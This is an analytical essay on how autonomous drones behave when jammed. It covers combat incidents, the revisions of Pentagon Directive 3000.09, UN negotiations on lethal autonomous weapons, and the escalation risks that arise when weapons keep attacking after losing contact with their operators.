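Jamming makes a weapon that steers toward radio signals more accurate, whereas it would turn back a drone set to return home. Someone still has to launch the weapon, so it isn't a dead-man design. But the transmitter it aims at may not belong to the enemy. In March 2003, an American fighter pilot in Iraq fired a HARM, an anti-radar missile, at the radar of an American Patriot battery that had locked on to the aircraft. An enemy who understood the seeker could also put a transmitter next to something the attacker would not want to hit.

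### From chosen targets to categories of target

With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target, but some drones now choose their own. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut in 2024 in which ten Ukrainian drones used AI to identify their own targets and killed at least two soldiers. This was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed people. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said "we know everything will be dead" in the area selected for such an attack.

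In July 2026, a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. The drone had no link to its operators in flight and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim, which makes it hard to say who intended the deaths.

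The immediate error seems to have been in steering, and a piloted drone can also hit a building. But an operator could not have turned this drone away, and jamming its control link would not have stopped it. If nobody is watching, investigators may also be unable to tell afterward what the drone detected or aimed at.

### The American rule on lost communications

The main American policy on such weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its first version, issued in November 2012, required designers to make sure that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms would not select and attack new targets by themselves "in the event of degraded or lost communications". Semi-autonomous weapons are those that attack only what an operator has selected.

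Under the rule, a jammed drone could finish attacking a tank that its operator had chosen but could not look for another tank. The rule did not cover weapons that the Pentagon had approved as autonomous from the start.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), which replaced the first version, no longer contains that sentence. Under its closest provision, an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must end an attack or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. A drone with no link cannot obtain that input, so it would have to end the attack.

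The old rule barred a semi-autonomous weapon from choosing new targets whenever it lost contact, but the new one requires a jammed weapon to stop only if it can't complete the attack as intended. If its designers expected jamming and its commander wanted it to keep searching for and attacking targets within a certain area for an hour, it could do so without breaking this provision.

Another part of the 2023 text replaces some of the lost protection. Three senior officials must generally approve a weapon that has both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes before it is developed and again before it is used. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need that approval. In effect, senior officials now decide whether to allow what was previously prohibited for one class of weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive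 the approval requirement in cases of urgent military need.

The directive also distinguishes specific targets from categories of target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not. The Russian drone used in July flew with no link. It would count as autonomous by the American definition if its operators gave it only the category "propane tanks", but it might count as semi-autonomous if they marked the particular propane tanks at that station.

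Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous may also depend on how a military chooses to use it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. If such drones kept failing under jamming, their commander could solve the problem by changing a setting, and would be under pressure to do so.

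On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Congress may add its own instructions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate bill with detailed requirements and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon.

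The revision matters because American planners expect to face the same problem as Ukrainian crews. A War on the Rocks commentary argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical as the United States prepares for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific fought without reliable communications. It also notes that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

### The talks at the United Nations

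Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Their draft as of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has no clause on lost communications. The closest provision would have states ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself.

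A jammed drone cannot receive a command to deactivate, but a timer on board still works. Because the draft says "and/or", a state could comply by providing only the remote command. Other measures in the draft, which do not need a link, would limit the kinds of target a weapon may attack, how long and over what area it operates, and how many attacks it can make by itself.

The expert group's final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, defines lethal autonomous weapons by whether a system "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention (quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Read literally, this would include a drone that a pilot normally flies but that can choose its own target when jammed. That reading would close the loophole for weapons that are semi-autonomous only by policy, but the EJIL: Talk! article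 warns that it could also cover sensors and computers just because they might contribute to an attack.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz still finds a gap in the report. The report covers human control before and during a weapon's use, but once a drone is jammed, the only human control left is in the choices people made before launch. Those people may never have seen the actual target, and international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. A commander whose drone unforeseeably killed civilians while out of contact would therefore be unlikely to be prosecuted.

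Some governments want to remain free to use weapons without constant human control. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's view that the text does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American delegates rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Requiring constant control would in effect ban any weapon that keeps attacking after it loses its command link, including drones with terminal guidance, so armies that rely on such weapons were never likely to accept it.

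In November 2026 the convention's review conference failed to open treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

### Why the nuclear argument does not carry over directly

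When a nuclear force loses contact with its commanders, the main question is whether they are dead. A drone's pilot is nearly always alive and has only lost the signal, so the same reasoning would have every drone hold fire. But the pilot of a drone with terminal guidance has already ordered the attack, so the main question is whether the pilot would have called it off after seeing what happened next.

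Let *c* be the chance that the pilot would have called off the attack, *V* the value of a correct hit and *H* the harm of a wrong one. Continuing is better than holding if (1 − *c*) × *V* is greater than *c* × *H*. Suppose that each minute brings a 1 percent chance of something that would make the strike wrong, such as a civilian car stopping beside the target. Then *c* is about 0.2 percent over the ten seconds of a typical final approach and about 45 percent over an hour of hunting without contact. The rule "carry on if jammed" is therefore much easier to defend for terminal guidance than for a drone that searches for its own targets.

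A single failure also does far less harm than in the nuclear case. One misdirected drone may kill several people, but it does not destroy a city or oblige another state to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Drone crews also lose contact often enough for their engineers to learn from it. An army that flies thousands of drones a month can count how many went astray under each lost-link setting, while a nuclear state may never see its default tested.

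A drone that returns home when jammed also doesn't undermine a threat of retaliation. The enemy saves a truck or a gun, but gains little reason to start a war it would not otherwise have started. This would change if a country relied mainly on drones to stop an invasion. An attacker confident of jamming them all would then be tempted to invade, just as a state is tempted to strike first if it expects to kill a nuclear rival's leaders before they can order retaliation. The defender would have the same reason as that rival to let its weapons act on their own.

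### When small errors could escalate

Small risks from individual drones can add up when an army uses many of them. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones a day that finish their attacks alone if jammed, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting something that brings another country into a dispute. The army should expect one such hit every ten days on average. If one in a thousand of these disputes led to serious fighting, the chance of serious fighting within a year would be between 3 and 4 percent.

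That sum leaves out common-cause failures. Drones that run the same software may all fail on the same day, for example if an enemy changes its camouflage or a neutral ship resembles a warship. A government can plausibly apologize for one stray drone, but 50 hitting the same neutral port would look deliberate.

Even a small warhead can also have serious consequences if it hits a target tied to nuclear forces. In May 2024, a Ukrainian drone attack damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks inside Russia to attack air bases that housed nuclear-capable bombers. The service said that some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to complete the attack along a planned route. Ukraine chose these targets deliberately, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But software trained only to recognize radars might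 not distinguish an air defense radar from an early-warning one, and in a war between nuclear powers, the country attacked could mistake such an error for the start of a nuclear first strike.

Jamming can also make it hard to tell an error from a provocation. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course, while Poland's government considered the incursion deliberate and asked its allies for formal consultations. Nobody died, and the two sides did not exchange fire again. If an armed drone had selected and attacked a target at a Polish base on its own, Poland would have found it much harder to accept jamming as the explanation.

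An adversary might cause such an incident on purpose. In a June 2026 letter to the defense secretary about the planned revision, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a rapid rewrite would put American troops and allies at risk. DefenseScoop quotes the letter's concern that foreign actors could manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause accidents, because a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. This would resemble a catalytic attack on a smaller scale, with the attacker provoking a quarrel between allies. It would work best against a weapon that chooses its own targets when jammed, since the attacker could first cut off the operator and then show the weapon something misleading. Strict limits on time, area and number of attacks, set before launch, would still restrict the damage because they don't depend on the link.
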